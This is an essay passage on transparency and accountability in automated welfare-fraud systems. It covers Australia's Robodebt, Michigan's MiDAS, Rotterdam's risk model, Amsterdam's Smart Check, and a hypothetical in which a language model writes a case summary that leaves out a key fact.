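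The robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes, but it went on for almost three more years. Seeing the absurd rule did not lead to the easy fix expected when a lender types 4% instead of 40%. Tribunals had meanwhile rejected averaging in numerous appeals, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A ruling could help the person who appealed, but the government kept applying the rule to everybody else. The commission's 57 recommendations include a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, which The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* lists among the main findings. Such a body could challenge a rule without waiting for each victim to appeal.

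Michigan had already made much the same mistake with its unemployment benefits system, MiDAS. The system averaged a claimant's wages over a quarter and treated the result as evidence that she had worked in weeks for which she reported no wages. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the eight she was unemployed. MiDAS would then accuse her of fraud, whereas Robodebt would have sent her a bill.

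The system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state reviewed some of them and found that 93% were wrong. A further review of 28,000 cases was about half finished in May 2017. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had by then upheld 7,582 fraud findings and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. Averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals, or roughly 4,900 people. The US Department of Labor has since disallowed the practice.

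The 47.5% may include some claimants who committed fraud that the agency could no longer prove, so it is not exactly an error rate. The agency reversed a finding based on averaging unless the employer supplied wages week by week. But a claimant would have needed the same weekly figures to prove her innocence, and the agency itself often had difficulty getting employers to comply. Her right to appeal was of little use if her former employer held the evidence and had no reason to look for it.

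### Inside Rotterdam's fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to score the fraud risk of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. Some had to show bank statements, and others received home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

The city's Court of Audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, examined the model in 2021. Its report, *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), found that residents could not see what part the algorithm had played in the city's decision to call them in. It warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results. It also found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. Rotterdam stopped using the model that year.

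Braun and colleagues, a team of journalists, then spent almost two years obtaining it. The city gave them the source code and eventually the trained model. It refused to release the training data, but accidentally included the records in a file of charts it sent them.

The model consists of 500 boosted trees, each with up to nine questions, and uses 315 inputs. Nobody could learn much by reading it, but the journalists could run it. They made two copies of the records, changed one characteristic for everyone in each copy, and compared how many people fell into the high-risk group. They also tested combinations of several characteristics.

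| Comparison | How much more often the model flagged the first group |
|---|---|
| Poor Dutch and good Dutch | 2.2 times |
| Women and men | 1.25 times |
| Mothers in financial difficulty and men with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 times |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | More than 5 times |

Having the model mattered because its outputs alone would have been misleading. Women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, but when the journalists changed only gender, the gap was almost 0.02. Other differences between men and women had partly hidden the effect of gender. In an artificial dataset designed to resemble the real one, the model flagged men slightly more often than women, even though being a woman still raised a person's score. Someone who could only count the people flagged might have concluded that the model favoured women.

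Like other tests that alter inputs, these tests can create profiles that rarely occur in real life, such as a 65-year-old with a small child, because they change one characteristic without adjusting the others. The journalists also didn't know which people in the data had broken the rules, so they couldn't tell whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others.

The records revealed faults that nobody could have found in the trees. Age was by far the most important input, but only 52 people in the training data, or 0.4%, were under 27. That age group made up about 7% of the city's welfare recipients. Many people had the language code 0, and the city admitted that it didn't know what this meant.

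The model was also inaccurate. Rotterdam's internal evaluation found it 50% better than choosing people at random. About 21% of randomly chosen recipients had broken some rule, so if "50% better" refers to this rate, roughly 32% of the people the model chose would have broken one, and the other 68% would have been investigated despite having broken none.

In January 2023, Rotterdam described its plans for a successor model in a privacy assessment, *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023). The city wanted to use "glass box" methods so that it could better explain each person's score, and it planned to train the model only on investigations of randomly chosen people. Even so, it thought the model would be hard to explain both fully and briefly to the average resident. In the meantime, the city was selecting people only at random, which is easy to explain.

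According to the same document, the official who investigates a resident doesn't know how the city selected her. This may protect her from an official who assumes that the computer must be right, but it also means that the official can't tell her why she was selected, however readable the next model is. The city stresses that a score has no automatic legal consequences, so she may have nothing to appeal against until the city changes her benefit. For the same reason, the European right to an explanation of automated decisions may not cover her score.

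### Amsterdam's explainable boosting machine

Amsterdam's caseworkers used their own judgement to decide which welfare applications to investigate, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, an explainable boosting machine (EBM) that would make this first selection. The final version used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. According to the city's entry in a public register, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check each flagged application, a second would investigate it and a third would make the decision.

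Openness about the model let people object to specific parts of it. The city presented the model to its Participation Council, which included benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 the council called for the project to stop. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, one of its objections was that treating year of birth as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. The city removed age and some other features but continued the project.

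Its first tests went badly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
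| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the second row because it thought all groups should share the burden of wrongful investigations equally. It retrained the model on reweighted past cases, giving more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the others. The gap between the two nationality groups almost disappeared, but a gap between parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't looked for, grew.

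In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the new model. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. Openresearch.amsterdam gives a different account of the final evaluation. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the test for bias was inconclusive.

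The pilot could not show which account of the model's performance is right. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers, so there was no current record of their decisions to compare it with. It seems fair to call the results on bias "inconclusive". If the pilot had covered 800 women and 800 men and had wrongly flagged 80 of the women and 66 of the men, the rate for women would have been about 21% higher, but a difference of this size would often arise by chance.

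The increase in investigations has a likelier explanation. More than half of the past cases used for training had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary applicants. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. If we correct for the difference between 50% and 7%, a score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of

(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096

or a probability of about 9%. This is rough, because caseworkers surely missed some cases and past investigations weren't a random sample. Still, it suggests that the city was investigating people whose applications were very probably fine. A higher threshold would have fixed this.

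None of these problems is visible in an EBM's curves, which show exactly how an applicant's assets change her score. How often the model is wrong about women or foreigners depends on how assets and the other features are distributed in each group and on which applicants really made a mistake. To measure those error rates, the city had to test the model on people and record their gender and nationality, which the model itself never used.

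The Amsterdam alderman responsible ended the Smart Check pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination, and the city council agreed in April 2024. An outside adviser had also argued that the city had not shown that it needed the model. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others in the city's own tests. One of Smart Check's developers objected that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. His objection is reasonable, because nobody can plot a caseworker's judgement on a graph, and the city had no equivalent way to measure and adjust its caseworkers' errors as it could the model's.

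### When a language model prepares the file

A language model that summarises a case for an official makes errors harder to trace. Suppose a welfare office uses one to condense Ana's file to a page, and the summary omits that she stopped working in June. The official reads it, applies the correct rule and refuses her benefit because of her earnings. The refusal letter faithfully states the official's reason, but Ana would not learn from it that a model had written the summary or that the summary was incomplete.

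The tools described earlier would not help much. AT2, which uses attention weights to link a response to the passages behind it, could show where each sentence of the summary came from, but an omitted fact has no sentence to trace. Asking the model why it left the fact out would not be enough either, since its answer might be plausible but false. Giving Ana a copy of the summary along with her file would help more, because she is the person most likely to notice that June is missing.

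### Which kind of transparency was missing

Publishing the model would have helped most with COMPAS. Everybody knew what the score was for, and defendants could argue in court, but they couldn't see the calculation they needed to challenge.

Disclosing the rule would have helped less with Robodebt, because critics had worked it out years before the scheme ended. The government lacked a lawful justification for using the rule, and an honest statement of the legal basis for averaging might have stopped the scheme at the start. In Michigan the most serious gap was in the appeal process, because claimants needed evidence that was hard to get. Rotterdam's residents lacked all three kinds of transparency, since they couldn't see the model, had no evidence that it served its purpose well, and couldn't tell whether it had selected them. Amsterdam was open about both its model and its aims, which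 let residents, advisers and politicians dispute whether the city should be using the model at all. The city never found an answer that satisfied them.

*Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, which examines a fraud model formerly used in a large Dutch city, argues that explanations should cover the whole decision-making system, not only the model. These cases support that view, but more explanation may not gain people's trust. In a survey of benefit recipients described in Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, the prospect of a right to appeal raised trust in AI only slightly. That response is reasonable, given that Robodebt continued despite repeated losses on appeal.
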